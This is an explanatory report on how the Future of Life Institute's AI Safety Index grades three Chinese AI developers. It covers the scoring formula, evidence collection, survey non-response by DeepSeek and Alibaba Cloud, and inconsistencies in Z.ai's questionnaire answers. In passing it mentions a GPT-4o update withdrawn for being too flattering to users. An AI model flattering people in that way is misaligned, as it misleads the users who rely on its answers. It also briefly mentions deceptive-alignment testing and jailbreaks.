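# Survey Non-Response and English-Language Evidence in the Safety Grading of Chinese AI Developers

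## What is the AI Safety Index, and which Chinese developers does it grade?

The AI Safety Index is a recurring report card on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collects evidence on each company's safety practices, and a panel of outside experts assigns letter grades based on it. The institute has published four editions, in December 2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and July 2026 (Summer 2026). News outlets report the results as a ranking, as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) did for the latest edition.

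Three of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition are Chinese: Z.ai (Zhipu AI in older documents), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. They came fifth, sixth and eighth, with scores of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Anthropic, the US company in first place, scored 2.66. The scores are based mostly on each company's published material and its answers to a questionnaire from the institute. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire, which makes their low scores harder to interpret.

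### The institute and its four editions

The Future of Life Institute says it works to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies, including biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, said at the launch of its *AI Safety Index* that the aim was to show the public where the AI labs stand on safety (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

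The institute is not neutral, since it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of its reviewers share that worry. In October 2025 the institute issued a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Reviewers now consider endorsement of that statement when they grade companies. This has helped a Chinese company at least once. In the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers acknowledged the endorsement by Z.ai's leadership. The institute does publish its evidence on each company alongside the grades, so anyone can check what the reviewers were given.

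The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), came out on 11 December 2024. Seven reviewers graded six companies on 42 indicators, an indicator being one item of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. Since then the design has shifted a little each time:

- Summer 2025 had seven companies, 33 indicators and six reviewers.
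- Winter 2025 had eight companies, 35 indicators and eight reviewers.
- Summer 2026 has nine companies, 37 indicators and seven reviewers.

For Summer 2026 the institute kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and on military use of AI. Two reviewers left and one joined. A change in a company's score between editions can therefore come from changes at the company, the new indicators or the different panel, and readers cannot separate these causes using the published averages. One reviewer, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, works in China and joined the panel for Winter 2025.

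### Six domains and one score

The indicators fall into six domains, which have kept their places since 2024 with small changes of name. In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) they are:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its current flagship model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and whether it lets outsiders test the model before release.
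- Current Harms (9 indicators): how the company's models do on public safety benchmarks, along with watermarking, user privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4 indicators): the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.
- Existential Safety (4 indicators): plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
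- Governance & Accountability (4 indicators): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10 indicators): what the company discloses about its models and incidents, which voluntary pledges it has signed, and how it lobbies. One of the ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

Reviewers do not score the indicators one at a time. Each reviewer reads the evidence for a domain and gives every company a single letter for it, with whatever weight on the separate indicators he or she thinks right. The letters then become numbers on the US grade-point scale: A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to D- at 0.7 and F at 0. The mean of the reviewers' grades is the domain score, and the mean of the six domain scores is the overall score. In symbols,

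$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{rd}$$

where $g_{rd}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gives in domain $d$, and $n_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded that domain. (Not every reviewer grades every domain.)

In Winter 2025, for example, DeepSeek scored 1.00 for Risk Assessment, 1.67 for Current Harms, 0.55 for Safety Frameworks, 0 for Existential Safety, 1.14 for Governance & Accountability and 1.74 for Information Sharing. The average of these six domain scores is 1.02, which the institute reported as a D.

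The conversion back to letters appears to round down. A score earns the highest letter whose value it reaches, so 2.66 is a C+ because it falls short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. An F covers every score below 0.7, so a domain can get an F even if some reviewers graded it higher. The Summer 2026 edition gives domain results only as letters, and DeepSeek has four Fs and two D-s. The two D-s contribute less than 2.0 to the sum of its domain scores, but its overall score of 0.47 requires a sum of about 2.8. At least one reviewer must therefore have given DeepSeek better than an F in a domain where the scorecard shows an F.

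Every domain counts equally, regardless of how many indicators it has. The four Safety Frameworks indicators together carry as much weight as the ten in Information Sharing, and raising the grade in any domain by one full letter adds about 0.17 to the overall score.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
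| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not in the Index | 0.33 (F) | |

(OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the Summer 2026 scorecard and a C+ in the text of the same report. The C fits the scale.)

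All three Chinese developers' overall scores fell, and DeepSeek's fell more than any other company's. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both rose to a C- in Current Harms, where benchmark results count for a lot, but fell in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, where reviewers depend much more on what a company chooses to disclose. DeepSeek fell in all four domains.

The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deserves little weight because their overall scores differ by only 0.01. If one reviewer had graded Alibaba Cloud a third of a letter higher in one domain, its overall score would have risen by between 0.007 (if seven reviewers graded that domain) and 0.017 (if three did).

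### The three Chinese developers

Z.ai, a Beijing company that develops the GLM models, is the only Chinese developer to appear in all four editions. In 2024 the institute chose companies by how likely they were to build the most powerful models by 2025, and it added Z.ai so that the Index would represent leading companies worldwide. Z.ai scored 1.11 (a D) that year and came fourth of six, ahead of xAI and Meta.

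DeepSeek, from Zhejiang province, makes the R1 and V4 models. The Future of Life Institute added the company to the Summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) because of its efficient training methods and growing influence in China, and it scored 0.37. The institute picks companies mainly from Arena, a public leaderboard, and when it checked on 11 April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced AI. DeepSeek released V4 after the cut-off for choosing companies.

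Alibaba Cloud is the cloud-computing arm of the Alibaba group and develops the Qwen models. It first appears in the Winter 2025 edition, for which the institute drew on the leaderboard's top ten as of 8 October 2025. Its flagship model in that edition was Qwen3-Max.

No other Chinese developer has appeared in the Index, so these three companies' grades are a weak basis for judging Chinese AI development in general. Their scores have also been unsteady. Z.ai went from 0.62 in Summer 2025 to 1.12 in Winter 2025 and 0.88 in Summer 2026, while DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 to 0.47. Both scores rose in Winter 2025, when the institute first gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards, but the summary may not explain the rise, because reviewers had one again in Summer 2026, when both scores fell.

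### What a low grade can mean

Suppose a school sends every family a form about allergies and medication. One family never returns it, so the school knows only what teachers happen to notice about the child. This is survey non-response, which statisticians also call unit non-response. Another family returns the form but leaves the medication line blank, which is item non-response. The school has most of that family's answers, but the blank could mean that the child takes no medication, that the parents would rather not say, or that they skipped the line by accident.

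In Summer 2026, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond to the survey. Z.ai returned the questionnaire with some questions unanswered, which is item non-response. The panel still gave all three companies a letter grade in every domain.

When the evidence is thin, a low grade may mean that the company's practice is weak, or that the raters did not read a document the company published, for instance because it is in Chinese. It may also mean that the company follows the practice but has never published a description of it. In 2024, for example, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in its survey answers that it watermarks AI-generated content, but the institute could apparently find no description of this on the company's website. Without the survey, reviewers would have had no sign of the practice.

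The Future of Life Institute concedes in its Summer 2026 report that companies' control over disclosure makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor strategy and implementation. Its reviewers faced this difficulty in the Governance & Accountability domain, where some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Both remarks are accurate, but neither shows whether an engineer at DeepSeek could safely raise concerns. All three companies got an F in that domain.

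Some of the low marks do not depend on disclosure in this way, because outsiders can run safety benchmarks on a model without the developer's help. Reviewers found that DeepSeek's benchmark results were well below those of most other companies. This is fairly direct evidence of weak safeguards, and answering the questionnaire would not have changed it.

In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute warned that its method was "rather Western-centric", that it rewarded self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that language barriers might have affected its assessment of sources in other languages. The limitations sections of the next two editions do not mention language. The institute's remedy was the summary of Chinese regulation, which describes for reviewers what the law requires of companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud but is not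 a substitute for what those companies have published in Chinese.

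## How is the evidence on a company gathered?

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose the companies in April, collected public documents about them, e-mailed them a questionnaire, and arranged the results in grading sheets for the reviewers. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent out the sheets the same day.

A company can use the questionnaire to show the reviewers documents that the institute's staff missed, such as a safety policy, by linking to them in its answers. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer, so the evidence on them was limited to what the staff found on their own.

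### Choosing the companies

The staff started from the Arena ranking of 11 April 2026. The Arena team also gave them older rankings, which showed how long each company had kept a model near the top. They then considered whether each company was still investing in the most advanced models, and required the list to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

Mistral is the only European company in the edition, so the rule guaranteed a place for it or another European developer. The rule explains less about the Chinese entries, because any one of the three would have filled the Asian place. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in the Index through an exception it had made once before, for Meta in Winter 2025. The exception lasts for one edition, so DeepSeek may need a top-ten model to appear in the next one.

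### What the staff collect

Desk research supplies most of the evidence. The institute admits these kinds of material:

- system cards, which are documents that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests
- peer-reviewed papers on safety methods
- official policies, and blog posts about safety commitments
- recordings or transcripts of interviews with company leaders, and of their testimony to government bodies
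- results on outside safety benchmarks
- reports in credible news outlets
- assessments by independent research organisations.

The staff use a company's own documents rather than other people's accounts of them wherever possible. They also use investigative journalism because it reveals practices that companies have not disclosed. The institute does not list the outlets it considers credible, so a reader cannot tell how it treats the Chinese business press.

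Several outside groups help with particular domains. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, supplied its list of indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain and the evidence it had collected on them. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute imported SaferAI's whole assessment, but since then the institute's own reviewers have done the scoring. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people at AI companies who want to report risks, helped analyze whistleblowing policies. For safety research, the staff used AILabWatch, a tracker last updated in September 2025, and added newer papers and papers from companies it does not cover.

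Much of this help adds little evidence on the Chinese developers, because none of the three has published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy for SaferAI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative to analyse. But testers can run the benchmarks on a Chinese model as easily as on an American one.

### The search method and its languages

The institute says it applied "consistent search protocols" and evidence standards to every company. The same phrase appears in the Summer 2025 and Winter 2025 editions. But none of the three methodology sections explains the protocols. They do not list the search terms or websites, or say which languages the staff searched in.

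A consistent search can still produce uneven evidence. Suppose the staff ran the same English queries for all nine companies. They would find most of what Anthropic has published but miss whatever DeepSeek has published only in Chinese. To cover the companies equally well, they would need Chinese queries for the Chinese developers and perhaps French ones for Mistral.

For DeepSeek's views on extreme risks, the staff linked in the sheets to Reuters and the South China Morning Post, which both publish in English. For the company's work on technical standards, they linked to a Chinese government database, so they consulted at least some Chinese pages. The links don't show how thoroughly they searched.

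The uncertainty is greatest where the staff report that they found nothing. Alibaba Cloud's entry on whether its leaders discuss extreme risks is a single sentence, which says that the company and its leadership "rarely engage with the subject publicly." The entry cites no source, which is natural for a claim of absence, but the claim's reliability depends on how thoroughly the staff searched. If they searched only in English, the evidence supports only the claim that Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss the subject in English.

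### The questionnaire

The institute e-mailed its survey on 20 April 2026. The table matches each of the survey's four parts to the indicators closest to it in subject, but the match is loose. For instance, the institute mentions OpenAI's answer about internal deployment in its discussion of Risk Assessment.

| Part | Questions | Subject | Closest indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policies | 16 | Who can report a concern, to whom and about what; protection from retaliation | The three whistleblowing indicators in Governance & Accountability |
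| External testing before release | 7 | Who tested the model, their ties to the company, their access and their freedom to publish | Pre-deployment External Safety Testing, in Risk Assessment |
| Internal deployment | 3 | Tests and safeguards before the company's own staff use a model widely | Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions, in Existential Safety |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 | Safety staff, state of the safety framework, emergency plans, notice to authorities, plans for controlling advanced AI | Several, in Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and Information Sharing |

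The questionnaire has 35 questions, the total given in the methodology section. The questionnaire's introduction gives 34, and the numbers in its four part headings also add up to 34. The discrepancy is in the part on external testing, where the heading lists six questions but the table has seven. The extra question, on testers' independence, is new in this edition, and the institute seems to have updated the total in only one place. The Summer 2025 edition has a similar slip, with 34 questions in the text and 33 by the headings. A box for clarifications follows the last question.

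Most questions are multiple choice. One is whether the company has a written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. The answer choices are no policy, notice to a regulator, notice to a regulator plus a public statement, and "other" with an explanation. Respondents can add links, share the form with colleagues, and skip any question they find difficult or inconvenient.

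The survey also skips some questions automatically, depending on earlier answers. A company that reports no whistleblowing policy skips the other 15 questions in that part, and one that commissioned no outside tests skips six more. A company in both positions would face at most 14 of the 35 questions, so a blank in the published answers does not always mean that the company declined to answer.

In Summer 2026, a company could also skip the whole whistleblowing part of the survey by replying that nothing had changed since the previous year, as Google DeepMind and Z.ai both did. Google DeepMind had answered in detail in Winter 2025, but Z.ai had chosen "prefer not to answer", so its whistleblowing answers were still missing.

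Two flaws in the external testing questions make the answers harder to compare. In question 17, the institute asks whether the company commissioned tests from independent organisations, defined as those without financial or governance ties to the company. In the new question 18, it asks what ties those organisations have. A company that pays all its testers could reasonably answer no to question 17 and would then not be asked question 18. Google DeepMind, which pays its testers, answered yes.

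The institute also left an old list of models in this part. It tells each company to answer for its most capable public model, but the list below that instruction has the flagship models from Winter 2025, including R1 for DeepSeek, Qwen3-Max for Alibaba Cloud and GLM-4.6 for Z.ai. Mistral, new in this edition, is missing. OpenAI ignored the list and answered for GPT-5.5, and Google DeepMind did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no such tests but didn't name a model, so its answer could refer to GLM-4.6 or a newer model.

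The institute tells companies not to include confidential information, because it publishes all answers in full after grading. A company therefore cannot use the survey to show reviewers an internal policy it wants to keep private, but it can describe the policy in general terms, as Meta did with its whistleblowing policy.

### Was there a Chinese version?

The published questionnaire and Z.ai's answers are both in English, and none of the three methodology sections mentions a translation. The Future of Life Institute may still have offered one, but a Chinese version would have been worth mentioning in Summer 2025, when the institute listed language barriers among its limitations.

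Translation would have solved only part of the problem, because the questions are written for an American or British setting. Their examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. One question concerns the safety framework that signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments agreed to publish. No question covers the registration of algorithms and AI services with Chinese regulators, or the labels that Chinese law requires on AI-generated content. A Chinese developer could have described these in the clarification box, but only if it guessed that the reviewers would want to know.

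### How long companies had to answer

In Summer 2025, the institute shortened the survey from its 2024 version and focused it on the subjects where companies disclose least. It has changed the questions little since then, though the timetable has changed more.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, as stated | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Survey sent | 28 May | 13 October | 20 April |
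| Answers due | 17 June | 31 October | not stated |
| Days to answer | 20 | 18 | at most 44 |
| Evidence closed | 24 June | 8 November | 3 June |
| Sheets sent to reviewers | 24 June | 10 November | 3 June |
| Grading ended | 9 July | 20 November | not stated |

If the institute accepted answers until it stopped collecting evidence, companies had more than twice as long to respond in Summer 2026 as in either 2025 edition. Yet five of nine responded, compared with five of eight in Winter 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond either time. A short deadline is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for their silence, though the institute may have set an earlier, unpublished deadline in 2026.

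It also does not say whom it contacted at each company or whether it sent reminders. A questionnaire that never reaches the right department produces the same blank as a refusal. The published record does not rule out a misdirected questionnaire even for a company as well known as Alibaba, though it may seem unlikely there.

### From evidence to grading sheets

The staff compile their findings into six grading sheets, one for each domain. For each indicator, the sheet gives a definition, a reason for including it, and an entry for each company with links to the sources. The staff highlight survey answers that are relevant to an indicator. Each sheet also has a short note on Chinese regulation and, where relevant, references to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In Summer 2026 the institute added references to new state laws in California, New York and Illinois. It tells reviewers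 to treat the EU and state provisions as background, not as grading criteria.

The entries can be uneven. On the indicator for how companies engage with AI safety regulation, Anthropic's entry covers its position on two California bills, an Illinois bill, and whether federal law should override state law. DeepSeek's entry is one sentence about its part in drafting a voluntary Chinese security standard for generative AI. Alibaba Cloud's is one sentence about a binding Chinese standard for labelling AI-generated content, and Z.ai's is empty.

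All three are word for word the same as in the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's report, while the staff added new material for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The sheet would look the same whether the Chinese companies did nothing new on regulation in those seven months or nobody searched again.

Companies do not seem to get a chance to correct their entries before grading. None of the three methodology sections describes such a step, and the dates leave little time for one. In both summer editions, the sheets went to reviewers on the day evidence collection closed, and in Winter 2025 they went two days later. The institute could have shown companies earlier drafts, but it does not say it did.

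A check by the companies would probably have caught at least one error. In the published survey answers, a reply about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears under both Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It is unclear whether the reviewers saw the same mistake. OpenAI could at least put its own account on record through the survey. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud skipped the survey, and the institute describes no way for them to have corrected a mistake before publication.

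### What the reviewers receive

The reviewers received the sheets and the survey answers together. Along with their grades, they could comment on a single company or a whole domain. In Winter 2025, a domain score required grades from at least three reviewers. This minimum does not appear in the Summer 2026 methodology.

The institute does not describe any searching by the reviewers. A reviewer who works in China, as Yi Zeng does, may know of documents missing from the sheets, and the methodology does not forbid using that knowledge. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether it affected them.

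The sheets also reflect the institute's earlier decision to build its indicators around practices that companies disclose enough about to compare. For example, companies rarely publish what they spend on protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model), so the institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models instead. In Summer 2025 it conceded that several indicators had limited applicability to Chinese firms, but it has kept almost all of that edition's indicators since.

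Choosing indicators in this way makes it easier to tell poor transparency from poor practice, but it does not remove the problem. The staff cannot verify what companies tell them and must assume that official statements are true. So if two companies both ran an emergency drill last year but only one reported it in the survey, the reviewers would probably have evidence of only one drill.

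## Which Chinese developers answered the survey, and what did they disclose?

Z.ai has answered the survey in all four editions of the Index. The Future of Life Institute has sent the survey to DeepSeek three times and Alibaba Cloud twice, and neither has answered. All the reviewers' questionnaire evidence about Chinese developers therefore comes from Z.ai, and several of its answers changed between editions in ways that are hard to explain.

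### The response record

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | not in the Index | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | not in the Index | not in the Index | No |
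| Total | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The table leaves out the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Z.ai answered that year, and xAI seems to have done so too, because the institute described xAI's silence in Summer 2026 as the company's first. Probably no more than four companies answered in 2024, because Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the press release for the Winter 2025 edition, wrote that five companies had taken part "for the first time." OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had all answered a few months earlier, so the phrase must mean that the number of participants had never reached five before.

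Non-response is common outside China too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not answer the Summer 2025 survey, yet Anthropic still got that edition's highest score. Over the three editions in the table, the institute asked for 24 responses and got 13. The US companies (counting Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google) returned 10 of 15, and the Chinese companies returned 3 of 8. But all three Chinese responses came from Z.ai, so the Chinese response rate reflects the habits of three companies and is no guide to how a fourth would behave.

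Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering the survey in Winter 2025. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete it. Meta did so for the next edition, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

### What Z.ai answered

Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing part of its last two questionnaires, which left it 19 of the 34 questions to answer in Winter 2025. In Summer 2026 it also reported no outside testing, which left it 14 of the 35.

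The table shows its answers to the main questions in the last part of the survey, on safety practices, frameworks and teams. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

| Question | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many technical safety staff? | Confidential | 20 to 30 | 10 or more |
| What is the status of the safety framework? | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress | None published |
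| Is there a plan for keeping AGI safe and controllable? | Yes, internally | No, but working on it | Yes, internally |
| Must the company notify authorities if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk? | Yes, a regulator | Yes, a regulator | Yes, a regulator |
| How many of the five emergency measures are in place? | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Did it test the model after fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks? | Yes, in three or more areas | Yes, in three or more areas | Yes, in one or two areas |

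Z.ai gave no links to documents, and it left the clarification box at the end of the survey empty in all three editions. OpenAI filled in the box each time and linked to dozens of pages. Reviewers had to decide how far to trust Z.ai's ticked answers with very little to support them.

### External testing

In Winter 2025, Z.ai said that an outside organisation had tested its flagship model before release. It identified the tester as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, and listed the subject of the tests as "General Safety Issues."

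The question was about dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. "General Safety Issues" could include those, but could equally mean checks for illegal or offensive content. In its answer to the same question, OpenAI named the subject each of its testers covered.

Z.ai also said its testers could publish their findings after release without the company's approval. As stated, these terms are better than those offered by Anthropic and xAI, which both reserved the right to review findings before publication. The institute listed this among Z.ai's progress highlights for the edition and described it as a meaningful step toward external oversight.

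In Summer 2026, Z.ai answered no to the same question. The company may have stopped commissioning tests, CAICT may have tested the earlier model but not the newer one, or Z.ai may have decided that CAICT did not meet the survey's definition of independence. Z.ai had room on the questionnaire to explain its answer but didn't, and its entry in the new report no longer includes the highlight.

### Internal deployment

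AI companies often let their own staff use a model before the public can. The survey asks whether outside tests came before or after wide internal use, how strict the company's testing rules are for internal use, and which safeguards it applies. The safeguards listed include keeping logs of all internal use for at least 30 days and restricting access to "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes models refuse harmful requests.

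The first question did not apply to Z.ai in Summer 2026, because the company had reported no outside tests. The institute did list "internal-deployment threat mitigation" among the company's progress highlights. But outsiders have little way to check such measures, because benchmarks test the publicly available model and don't show who inside the company can use an unreleased one.

### Incident response

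Z.ai's answers on emergencies look the strongest. In Summer 2026 it ticked all five measures on the list:

- It can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off abilities such as web browsing, and has tested this too.
- It has held at least one full live emergency drill in the past year.
- It has a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
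- It has 24-hour contacts at the relevant government agencies for specific risks, such as biological or cyber risks.

Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai ticked every measure on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic chose "other" and described or linked to their procedures, while Google DeepMind and Meta left the question blank. In Summer 2025, Z.ai had ticked every measure except the drill, so it may have held its first drill in the following months.

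However, saying in a survey that a company has a duty roster is much easier than running one. OpenAI gave an example that outsiders can look up, its withdrawal of an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, while Z.ai gave none. In Summer 2026 the reviewers credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure," which seems about right for a detailed claim without evidence.

Z.ai also said in all three editions that it has a written policy of telling a regulator when a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said each time that it has no such policy. This is one of the few questions on which a Chinese developer gave a stronger answer than a leading US company. However, the limit is supposed to come from the company's safety framework, and Z.ai said in 2026 that it had not published one, so the reviewers could not know what would trigger the notice.

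### Safety staff

In Summer 2025, Z.ai refused to describe its safety teams, saying the matter was confidential. In Winter 2025, it named three teams (evaluation, safety and post-training), said they had 20 to 30 people in total, and preferred not to say what the teams did. In Summer 2026, it named a single "Safety Center" with a staff of "10+".

The two figures probably do not count the same people, so they may not show that Z.ai cut its safety staff by half. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant. Some of that work concerns safety, but much of it does not, so the earlier figure may include people who would not call themselves safety researchers. Also, "10+" is a minimum, so it could describe a team of 25.

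Z.ai wrote that its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and building classifiers that detect harmful content. The question also covered longer-term research, for instance on whether a model might deceive its developers, but Z.ai listed none. Its answer suggests that the Safety Center does not do this kind of research, though other teams may.

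Z.ai still disclosed more than some of the other companies. It was the only one to report its number of safety staff in either Winter 2025 or Summer 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic described their safety teams but did not say how large they were.

### Answers that conflict

Some of Z.ai's answers conflict with the Future of Life Institute's findings or with each other, most clearly on its safety framework. In Summer 2025, Z.ai answered that it had published a framework and was still putting it into practice, but in the same edition the institute advised the company to publish the framework it had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. Z.ai gave the same answer in Winter 2025, and the institute repeated its advice. Z.ai did not choose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" until Summer 2026.

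The wording of the options may have caused this. A company could answer that it had published no framework, or that it had published one and reached some stage of implementation. No option covered a framework that existed only inside the company. If Z.ai had an internal framework, the first answer would have hidden it and the second would have implied that it was public. Z.ai may also have misread "published" on an English form, or given a wrong answer. In any of these cases, the later answer does not show that Z.ai withdrew a framework.

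Z.ai's answers about AGI changed between surveys. In Summer 2025, it said that it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable. The Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai withheld the plan because its models had not yet reached AGI. A few months later, Z.ai said that it had no plan but was working on one. In Summer 2026, it again said that it had an internal plan, which it kept private because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain.

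Z.ai could have scrapped a plan and replaced it within a year, but it seems more likely that different employees filled in the form, or that they disagreed about what counts as a plan. In its Winter 2025 report, the institute cited the middle answer, that Z.ai was working on an existential-risk plan, as a promising sign, although the company had claimed six months earlier to have one already.

The answers on dangerous fine-tuning have a similar problem. In these tests, a developer trains its own model to be good at something harmful, such as cyberattacks, to see how far a malicious user could get. They matter more for Z.ai than for most of the US companies because it releases the weights of many GLM models, and anyone who downloads them can do the same training. In Summer 2025, Z.ai listed five areas it had tested: biological, chemical, cyber-offense, persuasion and political. In Winter 2025,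 it again claimed three or more areas but ticked only one, "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy." In Summer 2026, it claimed one or two and ticked the same one.

If these answers are accurate, Z.ai stopped testing whether its models help with biological and chemical weapons while those models became more capable. Z.ai may also have ticked the wrong box in the follow-up question in Winter 2025. A short exchange between the institute and the company would probably have cleared this up, but the published material shows no sign of one.

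### What is known about the silence

The Summer 2026 report gives no reason for the missing responses. What remains is indirect evidence, and most of it concerns DeepSeek.

In January 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had instructed DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. The institute's staff cited the report in the grading sheets as part of their evidence that the company and its leaders did not discuss extreme risks. Such an instruction could well explain the company's silence. Survey answers become public, so a cautious company might treat a questionnaire from a foreign campaign group much like an interview request.

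But the report is limited evidence because it concerns the media and does not mention research surveys. It also came out four months before DeepSeek's first survey and fifteen months before its latest, and the Index's material does not show whether the instruction still applied.

Some DeepSeek employees have spoken publicly about AI since then. The institute noted in its Winter 2025 grading sheets that the company's head of AI governance had discussed ethical guardrails at an open-source conference that September. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, also told a state-backed technology conference that he was pessimistic about AI's overall impact on society. Both could have had approval to speak, so their appearances do not contradict the Reuters report, but they do show that DeepSeek can discuss AI risks in public when the setting suits the company or the authorities.

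There is no equivalent report for Alibaba Cloud. According to the institute, both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have denied US allegations that they have ties to the Chinese military, so Alibaba Cloud seems to have no general rule against public statements on sensitive subjects.

Z.ai's record is the best evidence against a purely national explanation. It works under the same laws as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but it has answered the survey four times and even described its arrangements with government agencies. It is therefore unlikely that a rule covering all Chinese AI companies keeps the other two from answering. The institute suggests a cultural explanation, that information-sharing is less prominent in Chinese corporate life. This may describe a tendency, but it doesn't explain why Z.ai answers every time and the other two never do.

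### Conjectures about motive

Several other explanations are plausible, but no statement from the companies supports them.

The questions fit Chinese companies poorly. Almost half concern whistleblowing and none concerns Chinese rules, so an employee at Alibaba Cloud could reasonably have decided that the survey had little to do with the company's work. Z.ai partly fits this explanation, because it answered questions about staff and emergencies and skipped those about whistleblowing. But any company without a whistleblowing policy would have reason to skip those questions, wherever it was based.

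A company with no whistleblowing policy, outside tests or safety framework may not answer because a truthful response would look bad, as it would mostly list things the company does not do. This explanation also fits Western companies. The three companies with failing overall grades in Summer 2026 were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and none of them had answered. The explanation is weaker for Summer 2025, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond despite having much to report.

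An executive at DeepSeek who read the institute's Summer 2026 report might also see little reward for answering the survey. The institute described Z.ai, which answered, as more transparent than its Chinese peers, but it gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same key recommendations, word for word. It advised each company to publish a safety framework, move beyond "passive deference to regulation," and set up a whistleblower policy.

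The companies distrust the organiser. The institute credits DeepSeek with "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research," and DeepSeek might not want to help an organisation that campaigns against that goal.

The timing weakens this explanation, at least for the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. DeepSeek had already failed to answer in June 2025, before the institute issued the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also trying to build extremely capable AI, answered after it came out. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed it, which shows that the head of a Chinese AI company can publicly support the institute's most controversial demand. His signature may also reflect a good relationship between Z.ai and the institute, though Z.ai was answering the survey long before he signed.

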